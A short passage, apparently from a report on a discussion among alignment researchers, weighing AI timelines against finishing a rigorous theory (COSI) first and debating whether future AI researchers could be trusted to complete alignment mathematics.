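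Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained, and doubted that any method would noticeably reduce the danger within two years. On that view, finishing the theory first makes sense. If only a few years remain, COSI is unlikely to be ready, and Demski's less certain route has the advantage that companies could start using parts of it sooner. Wyeth agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency, but doubted that anyone could complete one soon.

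Vladimir Nesov, another participant, argued that unfinished theory could be valuable even if time is short, because future AI researchers could complete it and would rely less on their own judgement about what to work on. Demski replied that this makes less sense for work meant to give companies an alternative during the critical period, when having something almost ready matters much more. For COSI, Nesov's plan also requires people to trust AI systems with the mathematics of alignment before anyone has a proven way to align those systems. People could check a proof by computer, but they would still have to judge whether its definitions of "user" and "aligned" matched what they intended.
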